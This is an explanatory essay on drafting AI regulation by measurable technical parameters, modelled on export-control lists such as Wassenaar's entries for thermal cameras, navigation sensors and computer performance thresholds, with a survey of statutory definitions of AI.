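# Defining regulated AI systems by technical parameters, as export-control lists do, instead of by the term "AI"

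## What is a control list, and what is wrong with the word "AI" in law?

An export-control list is an official list of goods, software and technology that a company may send abroad only with a government licence. Governments have used such lists since the Cold War, mostly for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, navigation equipment and encryption software. The lists usually define products by technical specifications rather than by popular names. The entry for a rocket gives a range and a payload, and the entry for a fermenter gives a volume in litres. An exporter with a data sheet can usually work out whether a product is on the list without having to decide what counts as a rocket or a fermenter.

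Laws on artificial intelligence, by contrast, mostly define the term in a sentence or a paragraph and attach duties to whatever fits the definition. These definitions have drawn complaints from the start. Legislators could instead drop the term and, as export-control lists do, identify regulated systems by their measurable properties, structure, function or design purpose.

### The four regimes

Four groups of states, known as the multilateral export-control regimes, decide most of the entries. None of the groups is based on a treaty. Their members promise one another to control the same things, because a control in one country achieves little if buyers can get the same item from another.

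The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996. It has 42 members, among them the United States, Japan, India, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. It succeeded CoCom, the committee through which Western allies had kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It has the broadest coverage of the four, with one list for weapons and another for dual-use items in nine categories, such as electronics, computers, and sensors and lasers. Members can change either list only by consensus. A multilateral entry for AI chips or AI models would most naturally go here.

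The Group of Seven industrial democracies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It covers rockets, unmanned aircraft, and their parts and materials. Category I, its most sensitive category, includes any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. A research rocket and a ballistic missile with the same performance belong to the same category, whatever their owners call them.

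India's nuclear test of 1974 drew on technology and materials that foreign suppliers had provided for peaceful use. The test prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members and two lists. The "trigger list" covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, and is so called because exporting them triggers a requirement for international safeguards, including inspections, in the receiving country. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the members added a list of dual-use goods such as precision machine tools.

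The Australia Group was formed in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly from materials it bought through ordinary trade. Its 43 members, including the European Union, control exports that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. They list fermenters by volume, from 20 litres up, but list chemicals by name. A name works as a legal boundary when it refers to something precisely defined, as a chemical's name does. Thiodiglycol, for example, which is an ingredient of some inks and a precursor of mustard gas, is a single molecule with a registry number, so its name already serves as a technical specification.

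### A licence requirement is not a ban

Each member of a regime writes the agreed entries into its own law, and its own officials, not the regime, decide on license applications. The European Union merges the dual-use entries of all four regimes into one annex to a regulation that binds its member states. The United States has the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains and enforces. A state may also add entries that no regime has agreed on.

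An entry on a control list only separates products that may need permission to export from those that do not. Before shipping, the exporter checks whether the product is on the list and whether its entry requires a licence for the destination. If it does, the exporter applies with details of the buyer and the intended use, and officials can approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Many governments issue general licences for routine trade with close allies, so exporters don't have to apply individually. Officials can refuse licences for a given destination so regularly that the effect is close to a ban, and members of the missile regime have agreed to a strong presumption of refusal for Category I items.

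Governments also keep a catch-all control for products outside the list. It applies when the exporter knows, or officials have warned, that the buyer intends to use the product in, for example, a weapons programme. An unlisted product can therefore still be blocked from export.

Exports include electronic transfers as well as physical shipments. E-mailing a controlled technical drawing to a customer abroad is an export, and so is sending controlled software abroad over the internet, which is how AI models are transferred.

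### Models, weights and training compute

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it has learned from data. Developers start with random numbers, then repeatedly run the program on examples, measure its errors and adjust every number slightly to reduce them. The final numbers are called weights. At two bytes each, ten billion weights make a 20-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further, and the original developer has no practical way to take it back.

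Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that went into finding the weights. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at six operations per weight for every token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. Suppose a developer trains the ten-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens:

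6 × 10¹⁰ weights × 10¹² tokens = 6 × 10²² FLOP

A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a thousand chips would finish the job in about 150,000 seconds, or 42 hours.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, which suits a rule about models, while FLOP per second measures speed, which suits a rule about chips. Training compute describes how a model was made, but what somebody might export is the weights. A model with half as many weights and twice as much training text has the same training compute, 6 × 10²² FLOP, but its file is half the size.

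### Why the term makes a poor boundary

In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force on the city's use of artificial intelligence. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes how the task force stalled over which "automated decision systems" it was supposed to discuss. One city agency objected that the proposed wording might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had given up examining how the city used such systems and was only trying to define which ones deserved oversight.

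Lawyers use several criteria to judge a definition that decides who must obey a rule. It should not be over-inclusive (covering cases the rule has no reason to cover) or under-inclusive (missing cases that gave rise to the rule). It should be precise enough to make clear whether a given case is covered, plain enough for a non-specialist to understand, and cheap enough to apply that a small firm can find out whether it must comply. It should also not become outdated within a few years as technology changes. No definition does well on all of these criteria, because precise definitions tend to become outdated, and making them more flexible tends to make them vague.

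Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, tested existing definitions of AI against requirements of this kind and found that they fail the most important ones. He argues that legislators should not use the term to set the scope of a regulation at all, rather than try to define it better. In his view, policy makers should start from the specific risk they want to reduce and then define its main sources. He sorts these into technical approaches, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward; applications, such as facial recognition; and capabilities, such as the ability to act physically on the surroundings.

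The term "AI" is likely to fail in law because it groups systems by a loose resemblance to human thinking, which does not determine how dangerous they are. A program that recommends films and a program that steers a missile may both count as AI and have almost no risk in common. A crude scoring formula that wrongly denies people a benefit may not count as AI at all, even though the harm is much the same as if an AI system had denied it.

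Schuett's alternative resembles an export-control list, but his examples contain no numbers. Reinforcement learning covers a student's program that learns noughts and crosses on a laptop as well as the controller of a combat drone. Facial recognition includes the software that unlocks a phone. Without a threshold, a purpose or an exclusion, these categories are also over-inclusive, though less so than "AI". The proposal seems most useful as advice about where to start drafting a definition, and export-control lists are one place to look for ways to complete it.

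### What statutes say now

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, Aspen Digital, traces almost every legal definition of AI to one of four sources.

The oldest in US law comes from the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which Congress passed in 2018. There the term "includes" five things, and a system needs to match only one:

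- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learn from data;
- systems that solve tasks requiring humanlike perception, planning, communication or physical action;
- systems "designed to think or act like a human";
- techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
- systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots.

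Mark Dalton, who wrote the chapter on this text for Adams and colleagues, says it is broad because the Department of Defense needed a common vocabulary for planning and a basis for budget requests. He thinks it sets a poor boundary for regulation. It could arguably cover basic statistical models and rule-based software, and it encourages "AI washing", the relabelling of ordinary programs to win money or prestige. It also has no thresholds. A technician can measure the volume of a fermenter, but there is no comparable procedure for deciding how much human oversight is "significant". Dalton adds that other federal bodies have since used the text as a template, including for regulation, a use it was never meant for.

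A second source is the 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy. It describes a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by humans and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Congress adopted nearly the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It added that such systems perceive their environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. Nathan Walker, in his chapter for Adams and colleagues, credits the Act with dropping the comparisons to human thought and with naming no particular technique. Such wording should still apply when methods change. Taken alone, though, the words adapted from the OECD would also cover a spreadsheet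 that forecasts next month's sales.

Even this general wording soon became outdated. Walker's main complaint is that it lacks the word "generate". O'Shaughnessy had noted the same gap in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, observing that the OECD's list of outputs arguably left out systems that produce images or text and that a draft of the EU's AI Act had already added "content" to cover them. One could answer that a language model predicts the next token, so "predictions" already covers it. Both readings are defensible, and a developer deciding whether to comply would have had to guess which was right. The OECD later revised its text, but the US statute still has the 2020 wording.

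The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill that never became law, took a different approach. It would have regulated "automated decision systems", defined by the effect of their decisions rather than by their technology, which avoided the question of what counts as AI. Adams and colleagues note that definitions of this type did not need changing when generative models arrived. This is an advantage, and it shows that a statute can cover AI systems without naming them. But the New York task force failed over the same phrase, "automated decision system", so avoiding the term "AI" does not by itself settle whether a rule covers a spreadsheet.

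The most recent family of definitions grew out of the EU's AI Act and concerns "general-purpose" models, which people can put to a wide range of uses. Drafters have begun to use figures in these definitions. Eleanor Tursman, who wrote the history of definitions for Adams and colleagues, describes the European approach as an attempt to capture specific large AI companies by means such as thresholds of training compute. Tursman compares it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which identifies the largest online platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users. A compute threshold is the closest thing in AI law to an entry on a control list, but on Tursman's account it stands in for a set of companies, whereas the missile regime's 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres describe what the product can do.

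Drafters mix the families freely and often copy a definition from a law with a very different purpose. Nicholas Garcia, in the closing chapter for Adams and colleagues, takes the recurring trouble as a sign that AI is a shifting cluster of techniques, business practices and marketing terms rather than a stable category of technology. He does not blame careless drafting. Chemists, by contrast, agree on what thiodiglycol is, regardless of its trade name or advertising.

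### "Super Intelligence": a new label on an old definition

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the change applies to new correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents without statutory force. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

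The order gives the new term the 2020 Act's definition of artificial intelligence, so federal law covered the same systems on 30 September as on 28 September. A federal memo may now use "Super Intelligence" to refer to a program that recommends which letters to answer first. In the industry, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

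Practice since then has been mixed. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported from an internal cable that the department had extended the new wording to e-mails, speeches and official titles but not to legal language or historical records. Yet Giella found both the old and new terms on the department's page about Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains. She also found "AI" in half of the twelve projects listed in an announcement about Super Intelligence by the Department of Energy's Office of Science. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, sees a practical problem for companies because the two vocabularies refer to the same systems in some settings and perhaps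 not in others.

The episode is good evidence that a statute's effect depends on its definition rather than its label. Applying the export-control remedy would therefore take more than deleting the word "AI" from a law. A legislature that did so but kept the same definition would change as little as the order did.

This may not remain a matter of vocabulary, because Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. Wiley expects any such changes to follow themes from Kratsios's speech at the United Nations in September, including economic growth, national competitiveness and the promotion of American technology. If Congress adopted a definition along those lines, the reach of several statutes could change for reasons that have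 little to do with the risks they address. A technical threshold would also be open to political pressure, but the argument would be over a number, and everyone could see whether it had been raised or lowered.

### The case for a broad definition

Many people who know these problems still prefer a wide definition. O'Shaughnessy argues well for one, though he grants that no single definition of AI can serve every purpose. He distinguishes definitions that compare machines with human intelligence from those that list technical competencies. Technical definitions are more legally precise, which helps firms plan and supports the rule of law, but they go out of date quickly unless the drafter aims them at a very specific problem. Human-based definitions are vaguer but can cover inventions that nobody foresaw.

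O'Shaughnessy also argues that a definition written for complex deep-learning systems, which many legislators seem to have in mind, would let simpler programs escape regulation. In 2020, when the pandemic had closed exam halls, British regulators used an algorithm to derive students' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. The method was decades old, but it raised the problems of bias that people associate with far more complex systems, and senior civil servants resigned after students and parents protested. He concludes that regulators should default to a broad scope and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or when a harm is unique to complex systems.

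The British case is strong evidence against rules that apply only to sophisticated techniques, but weaker evidence for using the word "AI" in law. A rule on automated grading of public examinations would have covered the algorithm whatever its method. Such a rule defines its scope by application, as Schuett recommends. A broad definition of AI might also have covered the algorithm, but only if a court agreed that an old statistical formula was artificial intelligence.

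The argument from durability is harder to answer, because any number written into a rule about computing will probably need rewriting. Export-control officials accept this and revise their lists regularly, so they need a standing power to amend more than they need foresight. O'Shaughnessy wants something similar for AI, with a legislature passing a broad definition and faster-moving agencies then writing precise ones for particular problems. That arrangement has become riskier in the United States. Adams and colleagues point to the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still give an agency the power to fill in details, as it has for the Commerce Control List, but it has to do so clearly. An agency that narrowed a vague definition on its own initiative would find that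 harder to defend in court.

Defenders of a broad definition also rely on risk tiers. As O'Shaughnessy describes the EU's AI Act, a broad definition determines which systems the law covers, and a system's risk tier determines how it is regulated, from very little regulation for "minimal" risk to a ban for "unacceptable" risk. He argues that the law can combine a flexible overall definition with precise ones for each tier, provided officials can easily update the list of applications in each tier.

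This reply depends on separating scope, which is who and what a rule covers, from duty, which is what those people must then do. In practice, a single definition of AI settles neither, though it often appears to settle both. Garcia observes in Adams and colleagues that companion terms such as "developer", "deployer", "high-risk system" and "consequential decision" often determine who is covered and when obligations begin. He suggests that those terms would sometimes be enough without any definition of AI. Export control has the same division. The entry determines whether an item is on the list, while the destination, the buyer and the government's licensing policy determine whether it may be exported.

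The two questions are separate, but the answer to one limits the answer to the other. The Pentagon's five-part definition did little harm while it was used only to organise budgets and offices. If the same words determined who needed an export licence, every firm that sells forecasting software abroad would have to find out whether it was covered, with no measurement to settle it. The heavier the duty, the more exact the scope has to be. That favours technical parameters for licensing the export of chips or model weights. A broad definition may be good enough for a duty to tell people that a machine has assessed them, and a threshold in FLOP would not have covered the British grading algorithm.

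## How does a control-list entry pick out an item?

Fire brigades use thermal cameras to find people in smoke, and armies use them to aim at night. If every export of a "thermal camera" needed a licence, the fire brigades' suppliers would have to do a lot of paperwork for little military benefit. Control-list drafters therefore look for properties that distinguish the cameras armies want from the others.

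### One entry, line by line

The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), a guide to the controls in force on 16 December 2025, covers these cameras in entry 6A003.b.4.b. The 6 stands for the sensors and lasers category, and the A stands for the product group. Every category has the same five groups: A for equipment and components, B for the machines that make or test them, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology, which in these lists means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A "W" beneath the number marks text that came from Wassenaar.

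The rest of the number narrows the entry step by step:

- 6A003 covers cameras, related systems and equipment, and their components.
- Paragraph b covers imaging cameras, except television and video cameras specially designed for broadcasting.
- Paragraph b.4 covers imaging cameras with a "focal plane array", the row or grid of detector elements on which the lens forms its image.
- Paragraph b.4.b covers cameras whose array fits the description in a separate entry, 6A002.a.3.f.

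That separate entry describes a two-dimensional array of "microbolometer" material that responds to infrared light with wavelengths from 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres. Objects near room or body temperature radiate most strongly at about these wavelengths, so a camera with this array works in complete darkness.

Quotation marks show that a term has a fixed meaning. Double marks refer the reader to a glossary, as the first note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) explains, and single marks to a technical note near the entry. The note on microbolometers describes a detector that warms as it absorbs infrared radiation and converts the temperature change into a usable signal, so a supplier can't escape the entry by selling the part under another name. The fixed meaning can also differ greatly from ordinary usage. For crewed submersibles,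 "operate autonomously" means cruising fully submerged without a snorkel or a support vessel, regardless of who or what makes the decisions.

What an entry covers depends as much on whether an item must meet "any" or "all" of the listed conditions as on the numbers in them. Wassenaar's entry on shaped charges, which are explosives formed to focus their blast, covers only charges that have both more than 90 grams of explosive and an outer casing at least 75 millimetres across. A charge with 200 grams of explosive in a 70-millimetre casing therefore falls outside the entry.

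The notes come last, and they determine much of what the entry actually covers. Under one note, a detector counts as a camera if it has enough electronics to output a signal when powered. Another note excludes microbolometer cameras that fit any one of three descriptions.

The simplest of these exclusions is for cameras with a maximum frame rate of 9 hertz (nine pictures a second) or less. The list does not explain the figure, but the reason may be that a slow camera makes it hard to aim at a fast-moving target, yet still works for finding a leak in a roof. At nine pictures a second, a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour moves 2.8 metres between pictures, and an aircraft travelling at 250 metres a second moves 28 metres.

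Another exclusion covers cameras that see only coarse detail. The camera's field of view divided by the number of detector elements across it must be at least 2 milliradians, both horizontally and vertically. A camera with a 45-degree field of view meets this threshold with 320 elements (about 2.5 milliradians each) but not with 640 (about 1.2). At 2 milliradians, each element covers a patch two metres wide at a distance of a kilometre, so a standing person fills less than one element. The camera must also have a fixed lens and no eyepiece-style display, and must either produce no viewable image or serve a single kind of application that the user can't modify.

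The remaining exclusion is for cameras that help people drive. The camera must be specially designed for a civilian passenger vehicle weighing less than 4.5 tonnes, and an active mechanism must stop it from working when it is removed from that vehicle.

This applies only to complete cameras. The same microbolometer array, shipped on its own, still falls under 6A002.a.3.f, which has no exclusion for slow frame rates, presumably because a buyer could build a faster camera around the array.

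### Four ways of defining an item

Like most entries, the camera entry combines several methods. They are easier to judge separately because they require different things of the exporter and fail in different ways.

A performance threshold covers everything that works better than a stated level. Inertial navigation systems, for example, work out position from their own measurements of acceleration and rotation, without satellites or other outside references, and small errors accumulate. The UK government lists aircraft systems whose position error grows by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or less. This error is a "circular error probable", the radius of a circle that has a 50 per cent chance of containing the true position. After a three-hour flight, a system exactly at the limit would have a circle with a radius of 2.4 nautical miles, or about 4.4 kilometres. Systems with a built-in satellite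 receiver are also listed if they can stay within 10 metres for up to four minutes after losing the satellite signal, which would be useful to an army that expects jamming.

A structural definition identifies an item by what it is made of or how it is built. The microbolometer array is on the list because of its material, its two-dimensional layout and the wavelengths it responds to. The entry sets no minimum resolution or sensitivity, so it covers poor arrays as well as excellent ones. The manufacturer knows whether an array is covered without testing it. However, a new kind of detector may need its own entry, and the paragraph on arrays of this general type already has seven sub-entries for different wavelengths and constructions.

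A functional definition identifies an item by what it does. Entry 8A001.c.1.a covers uncrewed submersibles designed to choose their own course, relative to any geographical reference, "without real-time human assistance". It sets no minimum speed, depth or accuracy, so a marine biologist's survey robot and a naval drone both qualify if they are designed to set their own course this way.

Of the physical examples, this entry comes closest to defining an AI system without mentioning AI. Its wording resembles that of the US defence act of 2018, which refers to systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight". The submersible entry is over-inclusive, as the biologist's robot shows, but it isn't vague, and it is much easier to apply than the act's wording. It concerns one kind of vehicle and one task, and "real-time" is narrower than "significant". An inspector could put the vehicle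 in the water, cut the link to its operator and see whether it still chose a heading. It is hard to imagine a comparable test for "tasks" in general.

The last method is to define an item by what it was designed for. The list covers read-out circuits, the chips that collect signals from a detector array, if they are "specially designed" for infrared arrays on the list. It also covers hybrid computers specially designed for modelling or simulating space launch vehicles. A laboratory measurement may not settle either case. The exporter has to look at drawings, development records and contracts, which two honest people can interpret differently.

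"Specially designed" appears throughout the Wassenaar control lists without the quotation marks that indicate a defined term, because Wassenaar's members have not agreed on a definition. The United States adopted its own in 2013. Under that definition, an item is specially designed if its development gave it the properties responsible for reaching the controlled performance, or if it is a part for use in a controlled item. Exceptions exclude items such as ordinary screws and bolts, and parts equivalent to those already in production for uncontrolled products.

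Purpose can also take items off the list. Wassenaar exempts half-finished composite materials specially designed for purely civilian uses such as sporting goods, so a maker of tennis-racket blanks need not check whether the fibres are missile-grade. Such exemptions give exporters a reason to exaggerate an item's civilian purpose. In the camera entry, the drafters addressed this by adding a physical check, so a camera exempted as being for cars must also stop working outside one.

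The entry for towed hydrophone arrays, the strings of underwater microphones that ships use to listen for submarines, includes arrays "able to be modified" to meet its limits on spacing and depth. A technical note narrows that phrase to a few features that an inspector can look for, such as spare wiring that exceeds 10 per cent of the number of wires. When the manufacturer of a custom chip does not know what the chip will do, the exporter instead checks properties such as the number of terminals. A chip with more than 1,500 terminals is on the list.

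### Why physical parameters work

Good thresholds depend on a physical connection between the number and the military use, as with the missile regime's limits of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms. A simple early nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres is enough to reach a neighbour's cities in the more compact regions of the world. A rocket flies further with a lighter load, so the regime accounts for the trade-off between range and payload. This prevents a state from escaping the limits just by quoting the range with a heavy load.

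The 300-kilometre figure also appears in the entries for parts. The UK government lists certain accelerometers if they are usable in "missiles", defined here as complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft with a range of more than 300 kilometres. Guidance sets for missiles are listed if they can achieve an error of 3.33 per cent of the range or less, which at 300 kilometres means that half the payloads land within 10 kilometres of the target. That is very inaccurate for a modern missile, but a nuclear warhead aimed at a city would not need to be much more accurate.

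For navigation sensors, the connection is simple enough to calculate. An accelerometer's bias is the acceleration it reports when there is none. One entry covers accelerometers, for use at up to 15 times the acceleration of gravity, whose bias stays within 130 millionths of gravity of its calibrated value over a year. Suppose the bias has drifted by exactly that much, about 0.00127 metres per second squared, and nobody has corrected it. The position error grows with the square of the time, and after ten minutes it is:

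½ × 0.001275 m/s² × (600 s)² ≈ 230 metres

After twenty minutes the miss is four times as large, more than 900 metres. Halving the bias halves the miss. This relation stays the same however the item is marketed and whoever owns it, so the bias is a good proxy for usefulness in a weapon.

At higher forces, the list covers less accurate accelerometers. An accelerometer designed for inertial navigation that works at more than 100 times gravity is on the list however inaccurate it is, presumably because few things besides rockets and artillery shells subject a navigation unit to such forces. A similar gap between civil and military needs makes another limit easy to set. Satellite-navigation receivers for aircraft are on the list if they can provide navigation information at speeds above 600 metres a second. No airliner in service flies at even half that speed, so the limit doesn't affect civil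 aviation.

A threshold also has to be measurable, preferably with the same result each time. For carbon fibre, Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2024), which restates the Wassenaar entries under Canadian numbers, sets minimums for stiffness and strength, both relative to weight. The minimum strength is 268,200 metres, which means that a fibre of that strength could hang 268 kilometres down before it snapped under its own weight. A technical note names the test, Method A of the international standard ISO 10618, so a seller and a customs laboratory testing the same reel should get nearly the same answer.

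Often nobody has to run a new test, because the maker has already tested the product in order to sell it. Many entries refer to what the maker has "rated" or "specified" a device to do, and one on acoustic components takes the figure from the data sheet. Where makers don't routinely measure a property, the drafters sometimes limit when they must. For example, makers of certain large, non-spherical lenses and mirrors have to measure surface roughness only if they set out to meet the listed level.

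The method has weaknesses even for physical goods, because civil users can need the same performance as military ones. Airliners need accurate inertial navigation, so the drafters exempt systems that a member state's aviation authority has certified for civil aircraft. The exemption depends on the certificate, so an exempt system may be as accurate as one that needs a licence. The camera entry relies even more on conditions other than performance. Once carmakers wanted thermal imaging, wavelength and frame rate no longer separated military from automotive uses, and the drafters had to add conditions about vehicle weight and tamper-proofing. A numerical threshold works best where civil users don't need the controlled performance, and it requires more exceptions as they come to need it.

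Some limits are also easier to undo than others. A camera's speed may depend on a software setting, whereas a rocket's range can't be raised from 200 to 400 kilometres by entering a password. The nuclear suppliers have an entry for codes or keys that release the full performance of certain cameras, which treats the key itself as controlled technology. The thermal-camera exclusion refers only to the "maximum frame rate", which leaves some room for argument about whether it covers a fast camera that its maker has slowed down.

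### How Wassenaar chooses items

Wassenaar's members have published the criteria they use to select dual-use items. The text, which is in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), dates from 1994 and so is older than the Arrangement itself. The members last amended it in 2005. An item should be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities, meaning those that the separate Munitions List covers. The members then evaluate it against four further points:

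- whether buyers can get it from states outside the Arrangement;
- whether members can control its export effectively;
- whether they can make "a clear and objective specification of the item";
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case Wassenaar should normally leave it alone.

The requirement for a clear and objective specification matters most to anyone hoping to borrow the method. It rules out much of the language in AI statutes, which relies heavily on words like "humanlike" and "significant". An item can be very important to an army and still make a bad entry if an exporter, a customs officer and a judge would each draw its boundary in a different place. But the requirement is not absolute. Under the text, members evaluate items against these points, so they can still accept a poor specification for something they badly want to control.

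Evans (2009), in the doctoral thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, treats international export control as resting on three assumptions: that the items can be defined, that governments can know whom the controls should target, and that they can control the transfer of technology at all. These do seem to be assumptions, since accelerometers satisfy all three fairly well, but that doesn't show that every technology that worries a defence ministry can be clearly specified.

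Wassenaar has stricter criteria for its Sensitive List, a subset of items that warrant closer attention. These items must be key elements directly related to advanced conventional military capabilities, and their spread must threaten to significantly undermine the Arrangement's objectives. Under the criteria, members are to leave out general commercial materials and components and, where appropriate, work out the thresholds case by case. Engineers and officials therefore negotiate each figure for one kind of product, rather than deriving it from a general formula for military importance.

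Items can also stop meeting the criteria. In 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement removed its entries for underwater vision and light systems and some temperature sensors because its members now think they have no military significance. The British list of 16 December 2025 still had entries for both kinds of underwater equipment. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, which carries the version agreed that month, changes may take effect on different dates in different member states, so one member can still list an item after another has removed it.

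### Catch-all controls

A determined buyer can use a published threshold to choose an item that falls just outside the controls. For example, the camera entry doesn't cover a thermal camera with a frame rate of 9 hertz, but an army that can't get a faster one may well find a use for it. Lists also omit items that nobody thought of and items too common for a licence requirement to make sense. Governments use catch-all controls to address these gaps.

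Wassenaar's version, which dates from 2003, covers unlisted dual-use items going to a destination under a binding UN Security Council arms embargo, or under a regional arms embargo that the exporting state observes. If officials tell the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for a military end-use, even in part, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the officials, who then decide whether to require a licence. Each state defines "military end-use" for itself, but the Wassenaar Arrangement offers as a guide any use in conjunction with an item on that state's military list, so an ordinary cable could qualify if the buyer meant to fit it to a tank.

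The great advantage of a catch-all is that it needs no definition of the item, so it applies even to goods that did not exist when officials wrote it. But exporters have to judge the buyer, which they may be unable to do, rather than the product, which they can check on a data sheet. A buyer who lies convincingly, or who orders through a company in a country without an embargo, will often get the goods. The control also depends on officials learning about a sale before it happens. A catch-all works as a supplement to a list, but on its own it would leave most exporters guessing, and governments would have to investigate customers one by one.

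Drafters also close some loopholes within the list itself. Wassenaar's section on materials includes a warning to exporters not to evade a control by passing off crude or half-finished metal as a finished product. The warning sets no numerical threshold and relies on an official's judgement of what the metal "in reality" is.

### The labels that remain

Control lists include some names. Chemical names cause no problems because each refers to a specific molecule. The Wassenaar Arrangement applies its chemical controls to any substance with the same structural formula as a listed one, whatever its name or registry number.

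Some computing entries give little more than a name. Entry 3A001.a.9 on the British list reads, in full, "Neural network integrated circuits". A neural network is a program, or in this case a circuit, made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths it learns from data. Nearly all of today's prominent AI models are neural networks. The entry specifies no speed, size or number of connections. The list puts defined terms in quotation marks, and this phrase has none there, so there is no definition to look up. The entry identifies a whole technology by its popular name, which control lists are supposed to avoid.

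Read literally, the entry could include the part of a phone's processor that recognises faces in photographs. But under a general note, if a chip's maker designed it for a specific function in other equipment, the chip has the same control status as that equipment, so a chip made only for one phone would probably have the phone's status. The note helps much less with a general-purpose chip that any customer can use to run neural networks. Its maker has to guess whether the drafters meant every chip that can run them, only chips built for nothing else, or only circuits that physically imitate nerve cells.

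The entry for "neural computers", 4A004.b, also has no performance threshold, but a technical note defines the term. It describes devices built or adapted to "mimic the behaviour of a neuron" or a group of neurons, and distinguished by hardware that can change the weights and number of connections between its components based on previous data. An ordinary server that trains a neural network does not obviously meet this definition, because it stores the weights as numbers in memory and performs arithmetic on them without changing its wiring. On that reading, the entry excludes most of the machines that train today's AI models. It would still cover a laboratory chip with ten artificial neurons that rewired themselves as they learned, because it sets no minimum size.

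A definition can greatly change which items a name covers, as a neighbouring paragraph on "systolic array computers" shows. The paragraph probably does not apply to Google's AI chips, even though they multiply numbers in what their designers call a systolic array. The technical note requires that the user can control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates, the smallest switching elements on a chip, and Google's customers can't do that.

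The entries for neural-network chips and computers both seem to fail Wassenaar's test of a clear and objective specification, the chip entry much more plainly. Neither uses a performance parameter, so they are not evidence against the parameter method. They show that when drafters had no agreed measure for a technology, they sometimes used its name instead. The British government has since added a cross-reference under the chip entry to a separate control for chips above a stated level of processing performance.

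## What happened when computers and chips were defined by a number?

Since 1991, governments have controlled exports of fast computers by giving each machine a single performance score. Weapons designers need fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions, and speed is easy to check because makers advertise it and an engineer can calculate a peak speed from a data sheet. But a limit on speed goes out of date much sooner than a limit on an accelerometer's bias, because an office computer can be as fast as a weapons laboratory's machine from ten or fifteen years earlier. Officials have raised the limit many times and replaced the scoring formula once. In 2022 the United States added a separate measure for AI chips, and chipmakers began designing products to score just below that measure's threshold.

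### Composite theoretical performance

The first formula, composite theoretical performance (CTP), gave a score in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The exporter took each processor's peak rate of arithmetic and adjusted it for word length, the number of bits (binary digits) in each number the processor works on. Longer numbers are more precise and need more circuitry. The adjustment factor was:

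1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 16-bit numbers counted as half. The exporter then added up the processors' results, giving less weight to those that worked together less closely.

Nobody had to run a program to rate a computer. A test with real software would show more about what the computer can do, but the result would depend on how well the software was written. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the US Bureau of Industry and Security notes that better compilers and tuning can double an application's speed. The Bureau wanted a rating that was easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as one number. A theoretical peak meets all of these conditions, but it ignores everything else about the machine.

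The limits soon became outdated. In 1991 the United States and Japan treated any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, and the Clinton administration raised that figure to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, or above 7,000 to civilian buyers, in about fifty countries including China, India and Russia. Those limits rose to 6,500 and 12,300 in 1999. They rose again before a single limit of 28,000 replaced them in August 2000. That limit increased to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later, 95 times the military limit of 1996.

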